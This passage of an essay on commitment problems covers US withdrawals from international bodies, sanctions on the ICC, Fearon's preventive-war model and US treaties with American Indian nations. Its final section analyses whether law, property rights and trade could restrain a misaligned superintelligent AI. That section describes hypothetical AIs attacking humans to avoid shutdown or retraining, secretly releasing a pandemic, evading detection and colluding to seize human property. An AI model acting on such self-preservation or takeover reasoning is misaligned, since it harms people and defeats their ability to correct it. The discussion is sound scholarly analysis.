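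Three of the best-known exits began before that order, and each required notice. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect on 22 January 2026, and withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on 27 January. The exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect at the end of December 2026. The January order also covered the wider UN climate convention, with that exit due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

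In September the United States also gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had previously left. The Council of Europe, which runs the group, praised America's contribution and said cooperation could resume later, as Lee (2026) reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*.

That is a very mild response, and there are good reasons to expect others like it. Most of these treaties allow members to withdraw, so leaving breaks no rule and gives nobody a right to retaliate. The remaining members also want the United States back. It left UNESCO in 1984 and 2018 and rejoined both times. When 197 nations met for the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, the United States refused to take part for the second year running. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and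 Friedman, 2026) reports that John Kerry, a former American climate envoy, still believed other countries would welcome its return. A state loses little by leaving if it can save its money and come back later on decent terms.

Another reason the United States lost little by leaving the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization is that it still benefits when other countries cut their emissions or contain an epidemic. An institution can make a state worse off for leaving only if it can shut that state out of something it wants. The United States has kept its seat on the Security Council, its votes at the IMF, and its membership of NATO and the WTO. If it gave up the seat or left the IMF, it would lose its veto or its ability to steer IMF loans.

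This pattern gives Ikenberry some support, since the United States has not left the institutions his theory mostly concerns. But it also has the most privileges in those institutions, so a realist would expect it to stay too. Its departures are mainly evidence of which institutions gave it little that it valued or could lose.

The United States has lost its say in rules that others are still writing, a loss that is harder to measure. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the summit mostly by who took the country's place. If someone else does, the United States may like the rules less when it returns.

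The most systematic research on withdrawals is by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas. Their 2019 article, "Hello, Goodbye", records about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. States tended to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other influential members had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. Their later book, *Exit from International Organizations*, argues that governments often leave, or threaten to, to bargain for changes, and finds that leaving hurts a state's reputation and its cooperation with others.

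The finding fits Ikenberry's theory better than Brooks and Wohlforth's, because it suggests that the damage spreads beyond the institution a state leaves. Selection is a problem here as well, since a government whose preferences have moved away from its partners' would probably cooperate with them less even if it stayed. As in the studies of treaties, few of the states involved are great powers.

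### Staying and withholding

A state can also escape a rule by staying in an institution and stopping it from working, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals court. Lligadas González (2026), in *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law*, distinguishes disengagement from an active effort to undermine institutions, and sees recent American practice moving towards the second. Disabling an institution from inside lets a state keep the seat and votes it would lose by leaving, and it weakens the rules for everyone, whereas after an exit the rules would still apply to the other members.

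The UN depends heavily on money from the United States, which is responsible for 22 percent of its regular budget. The Charter sets only one explicit penalty for not paying. Under Article 19, a member that falls two full years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly. The penalty doesn't apply to the Security Council, so a permanent member can stop paying and still use its veto.

This small penalty has had some effect. In 1999 the United States came close to losing its Assembly vote, and Congress released $926 million, much of what the country owed. But Congress attached conditions, and the next year the other members agreed to lower the ceiling on any country's share of the budget from 25 percent to 22, which reduced the American share.

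*The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) describes the United States as supporting the UN functions it likes and letting others wither, although Trump told the Secretary-General in 2025 that he stood behind the organisation "100%". The United States backs UN arms embargoes and asset freezes. It has used its permanent Security Council seat to push peacekeeping missions towards closure, and its demand for political conditions in South Sudan caused the first fight in fifteen years over renewing the mission there. In 2023 it voted to let African Union forces operate with UN money, but in 2025 it blocked adequate funding for the African Union force in Somalia.

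Some of this is ordinary bargaining, and other governments also think that some missions have gone on too long. But selective support is a serious problem for Ikenberry's theory, which assumes that a leader has to accept all of an institution or leave it. If the leader can keep the parts that bind others and withhold support from the parts that bind it or don't interest it, it avoids most of what it would lose by leaving. In the table above, it would be trying to get 60 in the first period while still holding the others to the rules in the second. The others have little reason to accept this for long, but most of them would lose far more by leaving the UN than the United States would.

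### Attacking a court from outside

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States never joined, so it has no membership to withdraw from, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. An American soldier could therefore face charges for acts in a member country. In 2024 the court issued a warrant for the prime minister of Israel, which is also not a member.

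On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court, having already sanctioned more than a dozen individuals, including the court's president. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that this freezes any assets the court has under American control and restricts Americans from dealing with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

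The government also issued a licence that lets the court keep operating for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this would give member countries time to make progress on American concerns. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls it an ultimatum to the court and its supporters.

Washington is also pressing the court's members separately. It has promised "higher scrutiny" of those that rely on American aid, and Vásquez Cobo argues in *Structural Interference* (2026) that this forces poorer members to choose between the aid and the court. More countries are now leaving, which ABC News attributes to American pressure in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). Some governments have their own reasons for leaving. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the court had begun to look into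 killings there.

An earlier American campaign suggests that such pressure can also hurt the state applying it. A 2002 law cut military aid to many of the court's members unless they agreed to shield Americans from the court or the president granted a waiver. Many signed, but others refused and lost the aid, including several Latin American countries whose armies Washington wanted to work with. By 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was comparing the cuts to shooting oneself in the foot, and Congress had repealed them by early 2008. The United States reversed course without being punished, because it needed the cooperation of some of the countries whose aid it had cut.

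The sanctions of 2026 are much harsher, because a court needs banks more than it needs any particular army's support. They may also harm American interests, since a court that can't pay its staff can't pursue its case against Vladimir Putin. MLex reported in *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* that three of the court's judges are suing the American government to overturn the sanctions on them. As with the tariffs, a lawsuit may be the most immediate threat to the policy.

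Like the blockade of the WTO's appeals court, the campaign is evidence against the strong realist claim that institutions have no effect. It also shows the limits of exit cost as an explanation. Ikenberry's theory explains what might keep a leading state inside an institution, but it is much less useful for understanding one that can break the institution from the outside.

### A test that Schweller proposed

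In his reply to Jervis, Schweller suggested a test of whether institutions slowly change what states want. If they do, members should depart from the rules less and less often, even as the leading state's relative power declines. If members depart from the rules more often during such a decline, the effect is weak or illusory.

After eighty years the United States is departing from the rules more often, which counts against the idea that long membership had permanently changed its preferences. The test requires a state that is "clearly in decline", and it is debatable whether the United States meets that condition. China has gained on it, but in 2026 the United States was still strong enough to threaten a world court with closure.

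The other members have behaved differently. China, the main rising power, still supports the multilateral trading system, whereas Robert Gilpin, a realist Schweller had cited, expected an order to weaken when rising powers challenged its leader. Ikenberry attributes China's support to self-interest, not to any liking for liberal democracy. Most governments still attend the climate talks, and most WTO members still want new appeals judges. This is roughly what the bargain in *After Victory* would produce if it had bound the followers but not the leader. Ikenberry wrote that the United States tried to lock other states in "while simultaneously leaving itself as unencumbered as possible".

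## What happens to an agreement when one side keeps growing stronger?

Ikenberry's leading state accepts limits at its peak because it expects to need their protection later. A state that expects to keep growing stronger, by contrast, may sincerely want an agreement while it is weak, but it can demand better terms once it is strong, and the other side knows this. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later have the power and the reason to break it.

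### Why a declining country might attack first

War destroys things that two countries could have shared, so they should be able to find a division they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that power may be about to shift. An invented example, simpler than his model, shows how this can lead to war.

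Two countries share a prize, such as the revenue from a border province, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1. The rising country would win with a probability of 0.3 now and 0.9 in the second period. If the declining country attacks now, it can expect

$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.3.$$

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising country could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will not settle for less, which leaves at most 0.2 for the declining country. Peace is therefore worth at most

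$$1 + 0.2 = 1.2,$$

and the declining country attacks.

The rising country expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. Both countries would do better if the declining country took the whole prize now and 0.4 of it later, for a total of 1.4, and the rising country got the remaining 0.6. But when the second period came, the rising country could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it would break the agreement. The declining country can foresee this, so it won't believe the rising country's promise to settle for 0.6.

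Mearsheimer argues that states arm because they can't be sure of one another's intentions, but in Fearon's argument two countries may fight even when they know each other's strength and aims perfectly. Institutionalists rely on inspections and published statistics to keep agreements going, but these don't help in Fearon's case because neither side is hiding anything.

Fearon argues that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a lot of leverage over a country that relied on oil.

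Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders were worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without attacking either country. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held them to it, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon doesn't claim that this reasoning alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and he thinks their fear of its future strength made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That claim deserves some suspicion, because a government that starts a war has good reason to say that waiting would have been worse.

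### How fast the balance shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of commitment problem share a condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than peace would save. In the example, the rising country could secure 0.5 by fighting now or 0.8 by fighting later. That gain of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that the two countries would together save by avoiding war.

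A slower shift would have prevented the war. If the rising country's later chance of winning were 0.8 instead of 0.9, it could secure only 0.7, and the declining country could get 1.3 from peace, as much as from attacking. The war would also have been avoided if fighting were more destructive. If each side lost 0.15 by fighting, the declining country could get 1.25 from either peace or attack. Nuclear weapons make a war between great powers enormously destructive, which may be a large part of why the United States never attacked China while China was catching up.

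Sometimes the rising side gets its new strength from the agreement itself. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, both of which would help whoever held them in the next war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which a country gives up such territory without a war, as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Each time, the rising country demands the most its rival will give up without fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance a lot. A country can therefore lose much of what it had through a series of agreements, each of which was better than fighting when it signed.

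### Who could hold the rising side to its promise?

An exit cost can make the promise believable. Suppose the rising country would lose $e$ by breaking the agreement. It can then expect only $0.8 - e$ from a war in the second period, so it would accept as little as that, and the declining country could count on up to $0.2 + e$. Peace is at least as good as attacking now if

$$1 + 0.2 + e \geq 1.3, \quad \text{or} \quad e \geq 0.1.$$

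If the rising country were certain to win later at no cost, it could take the whole prize in the second period. The declining country could then count only on what the exit cost protects. The condition becomes $1 + e \geq 1.3$, so the exit cost has to be at least 0.3.

The lower figure of 0.1 also holds only if the declining country would fight for what it had been promised. In the second period it would get 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 by fighting, so it might well give in to a threat. The rising country could then take everything without fighting, and stopping it would again require an exit cost of 0.3. Fearon makes the related point that the declining side also has a commitment problem, because it can't credibly promise to resist later.

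The declining country can hardly penalize the rising country for leaving the agreement, because it will be too weak. Someone else has to do it, and their power over the rising country must not fade as that country grows. An outside power could do it if it stays strong enough and cares enough. The rising country's own courts and voters might also do it, as the earlier chapters on trade and human rights suggested.

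The rising country could also give away some of its future strength in advance. Fearon points to *compensation*, a custom in older European diplomacy that expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. Such a concession makes an attack less tempting, but only if the growing state can't easily rebuild what it gave up.

### Six hundred agreements with American Indians

The United States made hundreds of treaties with American Indian nations while its population grew from about 3 million in 1780 to more than 38 million in 1870. At first it needed these treaties. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes treaties as a pragmatic alternative for colonising powers that could not defeat the Indians. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was too serious to risk over a few intruders on Indian land. After 1812, according to the encyclopedia,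 the population balance shifted towards the newcomers, who came to use treaties to acquire land.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, measured how the terms of almost 600 treaties and other agreements changed between 1784 and 1911. He digitised the documents and had a computer compare their wording, using the short strings of characters they had in common. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then placed the documents along the single line that best captured the differences between them. Using characteristic words and examples that historians already knew well, Spirling worked out that the line ran from agreements with milder terms to those that required tribes to give up more land and resources. He could then track the average harshness of agreements from year to year.

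The terms of US treaties with American Indian tribes got worse for the tribes over the nineteenth century. In his summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling places the crucial change in the 1820s. By then the United States was strong enough to drive much harder bargains with the weakening tribes.

Historians had pointed to another possible turning point in 1871, when Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes. This gave the House of Representatives a say that previously only the Senate had. Spirling found little sign that the change affected the terms. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, "specific institutional arrangements make little difference to the outcomes for the weaker party".

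This is good evidence that the terms of an agreement follow the balance of power, but the test does not fully support the conclusion about institutions. The reform of 1871 changed which Americans negotiated, but it gave the tribes no new way to hold the United States to its commitments. After fifty years of harsh agreements, the terms may also have had little room to get worse. Demand for cotton land also grew in the 1820s, so the United States may have pressed for harsher terms partly because it wanted the land more. Spirling's scale measures what the agreements required of the tribes, not whether the United States complied.

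### Who made the United States pay for breaking its word?

In the early years the tribes could enforce their agreements with the United States themselves. In 1791 an alliance of Indian nations in the Ohio country destroyed an American army, killing more than 600 soldiers. They also hoped for help from Britain, which still had forts nearby. But when American troops defeated the alliance at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the British garrison at Fort Miamis shut its gates to the retreating warriors.

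Britain had another chance after the War of 1812. In the peace treaty, the United States promised to restore the possessions and rights the tribes had held in 1811. But it kept more than 20 million acres that it had taken from the Creek Nation a few months earlier, and Britain did not return to war over this. Britain was probably still strong enough to punish the United States, but it would have had to pay for another war mostly for the tribes' benefit. Spirling's turning point came in the following decade, when the tribes no longer had an outside power supporting them.

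Even when the federal government wanted to keep a treaty, it could not always control its own citizens. In the 1780s General Josiah Harmar's troops evicted settlers from land that treaties reserved for tribes, but more settlers kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. By 1786 the tribes had formed an alliance in response. Federal officials faced the same problem in California. In 1851 they negotiated 18 treaties that left the state's Indian nations about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate rejected them all. John Weller, a senator from California, argued that the reserved land contained minerals and that the whole US Army could not have kept miners out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem was real. The example with two countries treats each as a single decision-maker, but a growing country contains many people who never made the promise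 and stand to gain if it fails.

Sometimes the government broke its own promise. In 1868 it guaranteed the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, to the Lakota and other Sioux, and agreed that any sale would need the consent of three quarters of their adult men. Prospectors then found gold there. Congress threatened to stop the tribes' food rations and took the hills in 1877, with signatures from only about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, including interest, for the loss, but the tribes refused the money because they wanted the land.

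### A promise to the Creek Nation

American courts were the other possible enforcer, but an early ruling had failed to protect the Cherokee. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. President Andrew Jackson supported removing the tribes, and Georgia went on taking Cherokee land. In 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died on the journey.

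The U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) recounts what happened to the written promises the United States made to the Creek Nation, which it also drove from the Southeast. An 1832 treaty "solemnly guarantied" the Creek their new land in the West and promised that no state would ever govern them. The Creek asked for legal ownership as extra protection and received a deed in 1852. In 1866, after the tribe had allied with the Confederacy in the Civil War, the United States bought part of the land for 30 cents an acre and promised that the rest would be the tribe's forever. Congress later abolished the tribe's courts and pressed it to divide the land into private plots, many of which outsiders bought. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and for many years prosecuted Indians for crimes on this land.

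An Oklahoma court convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of serious sexual offences. He argued that the state had no right to try him because he had committed the crimes on the Creek reservation, where federal law allows only the national government to try an Indian for a major crime. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed, and also that the land had never been a reservation because the Creek had owned it outright. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Congress had never clearly abolished the reservation, so it still existed under federal criminal law, and it included most of Tulsa.

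Oklahoma had warned that as much as half the state, home to 1.8 million people, might be Indian country. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, Justice Neil Gorsuch answered for the majority that "the magnitude of a legal wrong is no reason to perpetuate it". State judges later applied the same reasoning to other tribes, including the Choctaw, whose court caseload has grown by 1,000 percent, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

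The ruling is evidence that a stronger side's own institutions can hold it to an old promise when the weaker side can't. The Creek could not have forced Oklahoma to stop these prosecutions in 2020. They won because the treaties were part of American law, and state officials obey court rulings even when they dislike them. The exact wording of the old documents also mattered a great deal.

But keeping the promise in 2020 required the United States to give up much less than it would have in the 1830s. The court did not give the Creek back any of the land that outsiders had bought, and Oklahoma could still try non-Indians for crimes against other non-Indians. In *Worcester*, by contrast, the Cherokee were trying to keep land that Georgia's settlers wanted. By 2020 the United States had already taken most of what it wanted from the tribes, so $b$ was low. A court that can enforce a promise only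 after the stronger side has little left to gain by breaking it would not have persuaded the declining country in the example to keep the peace.

The protection is also incomplete. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty*, a 2020 commentary in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Congress, and sometimes judges, had often broken such promises. In 1903 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may break its treaties with tribes. The majority in McGirt's case accepted this, adding only that "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so" (quoted in Courthouse News). To withdraw, Congress therefore has to face the difficulty and embarrassment of passing a law.

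A change of judges can weaken even that protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had been one of the five in the earlier majority. In 2022, the court then ruled five to four in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* that states may also prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Gorsuch dissented, and Mantle (2025), in *Tribal Sovereignty, Justice Gorsuch, and the Letter of the Law*, defends his literal reading of the law in both cases. The boundaries of tribal authority are still in dispute. Pablo (2026), in *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, reported that a federal appeals court would hear arguments on 17 November about whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and how far Muscogee (Creek) authority extends over members of other tribes.

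### Rising powers inside the rules

After the Cold War, American governments brought China and Russia into international institutions, partly in the hope that both would become more liberal. They also expected that countries which grew rich through trade would have more to lose by breaking the rules or leaving. By 2000 China had joined more than 50 international organisations, and it entered the WTO in 2001. Mearsheimer later called this policy possibly the worst strategic blunder in recent history, because the United States had helped a rival to grow. In Powell's terms, the agreement itself made the rising side stronger.

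Goddard (2022), in *The Outsiders*, agrees that membership did not stop either country from challenging the existing order. It even gave them allies, leverage over trading partners and a claim to legitimacy. She points out that Prussia was a core member of the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system for keeping the peace, when it went to war in 1864. Japan was a member of the League of Nations in good standing when it invaded Manchuria in 1931. She also names Nazi Germany, which is a poor example because Hitler took it out of the League in 1933, before his conquests began.

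Goddard mainly argues that institutions affect *how* a state challenges the order. A state with a strong position in them can change the rules gradually and win supporters, so it has less need for force. A state with little influence in them, and too few resources to build its own, is more likely to turn to disruption and violence. China has a strong position in existing institutions and has also founded new ones, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Russia never had much influence in the Western-led order, and Goddard interprets its invasion of Ukraine as a last resort. She recommends using institutions to steer rivalry into negotiation and make it more predictable, without expecting them to change what rivals want.

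This weaker kind of constraint affects only how a state acts, but it would still matter a great deal if it replaced wars with arguments over rules. Prussia doesn't fit this very well, because it had a strong position inside the Concert and still fought three wars in seven years to unify Germany. Goddard describes the unification as involving limited force, but the last of those wars killed more than 150,000 soldiers.

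The commitment problem could also explain the contrast between China and Russia. A state should avoid war while its position is improving. In the example, the rising country would give up the entire prize in the first period to avoid a fight it would probably lose. A state that expects its position to get worse has more reason to use force soon, and Russian leaders may have thought Ukraine was moving permanently into the Western camp. China could therefore have been more patient than Russia even if neither had joined any institutions. China's conduct so far can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict patience as long as China expects to be stronger later.

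## Could law, property and trade bind a superintelligent AI?

Engineers don't yet know how to give an AI system exactly the goals they want, so a superintelligent AI might be misaligned. Humans could then be like a declining country that has to bargain with a rising one. Many AI safety researchers are trying to get the goals right. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether the goals would matter as much if the AI had good reasons to obey the law and to buy what it wanted instead of taking it.

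*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, which does not imply that they have feelings, and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. Researchers have observed both.

### One law for humans and machines

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop the same month, most of the experts thought robots could be powerful as long as they had the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He argued that someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where they can prosper without being robbed, and hardly cares how its people answer surveys about values.

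Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares them to retirees choosing a country to live in. They would live on what they own, and in an economy as rich as the robots', even a modest holding should buy a comfortable life. He says this depends on the robots keeping the peace among themselves with the same law they use towards humans. He repeated this advice in *Chalmers Reply #2* and added that people should make less of the distinction between "them" and "us".

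The condition matters because robots that need the law to protect their property from one another can't easily suspend it for humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could work. It treats law as a commitment by most of the powerful to side with whoever is under attack. Suppose ten AIs each hold 9.9 percent of all power and humans hold the remaining 1 percent. An AI that seized human property would face the other nine. To win, it would have to recruit at least five of them, and any AI it approached might report it. Those that joined would also set a precedent that a later majority might use against one of them.

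None of this requires the AIs to care about humans, though human history is a poor test of whether law protects people without such care. People seldom rob the elderly, but kindness may explain this more than law does. The post suggests looking instead at people whom the majority dislikes, such as criminals or hated minorities. It guesses that the law gives even them some protection, but doesn't examine the evidence in depth.

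The argument fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, since it would not need allies. It also weakens if the victims are obviously different from everyone else. If every AI expects the robbery to stop with humans, robbing them sets no precedent for robbing an AI. Humans would then be a focal point, a target the AIs could coordinate on without risky plotting. The post therefore favours a wide variety of robots and human–robot hybrids, which would blur the line between humans and AIs, and warns against giving the two groups separate laws.

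One reader of Hanson's post asked why engineers who could build robots to value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. Given that objection, law offers hope beyond building in good values only if the robots would obey it for reasons of their own, which means they must have something to gain from it or to lose by breaking it.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think trade could supply those reasons. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. For humans, an attack means shutting the AI down for good or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it means permanently removing humans' power to interfere. They illustrate the dilemma with these payoffs:

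| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their size. Laws against harming humans would not change it, because a misaligned AI already expects humans to shut it down and has nothing worse to fear. A legal right not to be shut down would also help little, since the AI could not count on humans to respect it. A court could not enforce a general promise of peace, because nobody would be left to bring a case after a successful attack.

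Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, all of which corporations already have. An AI might supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power it could use for its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and an attack would end all future deals. If each side expects future trade to be worth $V$, peace is the best reply to peace when

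$$3{,}000 + V \geq 5{,}000,$$

so $V$ has to be at least 2,000. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Trade makes peace possible here without guaranteeing it, as in the repeated tariff game. Property also makes ordinary penalties useful, because a court can fine an AI that owns something.

The writer Matthew Barnett supports the same policy. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he expects misaligned AIs to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. In the comments, he imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a human. If it stole or cheated, humans might switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. If it had the right to own property, it could buy the wire it needs instead.

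A critic replied that a capable AI will look for a way around whatever rules humans set. Suppose an AI could double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, even with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett had cited Fearon's argument that rational parties can usually find a bargain they both prefer to fighting. The critic answered that the bargain here would amount to extortion, and that an AI acting in secret has no need to bargain at all. Barnett could reasonably say that better detection would change the AI's calculation, but the better AIs become at hiding their actions, the more his proposal depends on detection that humans may not be able to provide.

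The AI must also want something that humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein think this will stay true for longer than most people expect, because of *comparative advantage*. In an invented example, an AI can do either 100 units of engineering or 10 units of clerical work with an hour of computing, and a person can do 1 unit of clerical work in an hour. The AI is ten times better at clerical work, but for each unit it does, it gives up 10 units of engineering. It therefore gains by hiring the person for any hourly wage worth less than 10 units of engineering.

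That works only while computing is scarce. If the land and energy that support the person for an hour could run enough extra computers to do more than 10 units of engineering, the AI would gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading. Mohseni points out that the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid jobs for most humans even if AI is better at everything, accepts a similar exception.

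Salib and Goldstein also exclude from their claim AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking. They argue that a superintelligent AI might not be in this group if comparative advantage keeps human work valuable to it. The case for trade with a superintelligent AI therefore depends on whether it would still need people, which legal rights can't determine.

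### Why a thief might leave something behind

Besides trade, the threat of punishment might restrain an AI that needs people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers an AI that wants zinc for paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. If humans can still punish it, the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it, as long as humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one by one.

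If humans can't punish the AI, they may still be able to leave. Suppose that several AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything this year will have less to take next year. Let $G$ be what it gets in a year by taking everything, $M$ what it gets each year by taking a moderate amount, and $L$ what it gets in each year after a grab. The AI faces the same kind of choice as a country in the repeated tariff game. With $\delta$ again standing for how much it values the future, taking a moderate amount is at least as good when

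$$\delta \geq \frac{G-M}{G-L}.$$

If the three payoffs are 10, 6 and 2, the AI holds back as long as $\delta$ is at least 0.5.

The same condition applies when one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. People who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so the AI does better by taxing them than by taking all they have. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in his subjects' prosperity. An AI that can back itself up has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient.

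Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough for themselves, so there is little to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. If the zinc would be worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 4 by ignoring humans, it will pay as long as having to wait reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than half. Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

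In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can't punish, escape or persuade to think about the future. Even if people avoid that outcome, Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and says only that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output.

His result also depends on human output being worth keeping. Suppose the AI could clear people off the land and run its own mines there, earning 7 in each later year instead of 2. The threshold would rise to (10 − 6)/(10 − 7), or about 1.33, which no value of $\delta$ can reach. Patience would then make things worse for humans, because a patient AI cares more about the extra income from replacing them. Thompson again appeals to comparative advantage, since the AI may have better uses for its computing power than mining.

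Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage its work causes as a side effect. This borrows Coase's reasoning about people whose activities harm one another. But Thompson describes such an AI as indifferent to the resources that humans hold, so it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

### A city run by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject these hopes in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that a single AI might gain a decisive lead, which would remove the rivals that Hanson and Thompson rely on, or that several AIs might combine their goals in one successor. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if many AIs did form a society with its own property law, that society would have no reason to include humans.

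Other AIs might not regard an AI that took human property as a thief, just as farmers don't regard one another as thieves for taking eggs from hens. AIs might also be able to trust one another in ways that humans could not, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly supervising the building of a third AI to carry out their agreement. Humans who tried to join such an agreement would be unable to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

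Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice own most of the property. The mice make every important decision by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents are legally required to obey. Nobody could predict when this arrangement would end or what would replace it, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

This directly challenges Hanson's condition that robots use one law for everyone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because mice can't read a contract or complain when someone breaks it. Barnett emphasizes that humans can negotiate and plan ahead. But those abilities only make it easier for AIs to include humans in their agreements, and the AIs would still need a reason to do so. The reason given in the LessWrong argument is fear of setting a precedent, but that fear disappears if the AIs can verify one another's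 promises.

Humans might try to make a deal while the AI is still weak enough to shut down, offering it freedom in return for a share of what it later produces. This is the commitment problem again, and *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* adds that even if the AI could bind its future self, humans could not tell whether it had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the car runs, but a dealer who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will offer a broken one.

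Researchers at their institute showed in 2014 how computer programs could solve this problem. Their program, FairBot, reads the other program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code is different. Superintelligent AIs might do something similar, but a human can't read an AI's workings well enough to predict what it will do after it becomes far more capable.

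Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the treaties that European colonists broke with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer retaliate, which in effect made it the last round of the game. The historical record broadly supports this, since American treaties grew harsher as the United States grew stronger. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that some of the tribes in those agreements survive today. The comparison therefore shows that stronger parties sometimes break their promises, but not how often an AI would have a reason to.

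Barnett expects a superintelligent AI to have less reason to harm humans over time. He argues that as humans lose influence, they become easier to harm but also less of an obstacle. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely interfere with anyone's plans today. He adds that AIs might protect weaker parties because newer models could one day surpass them too.

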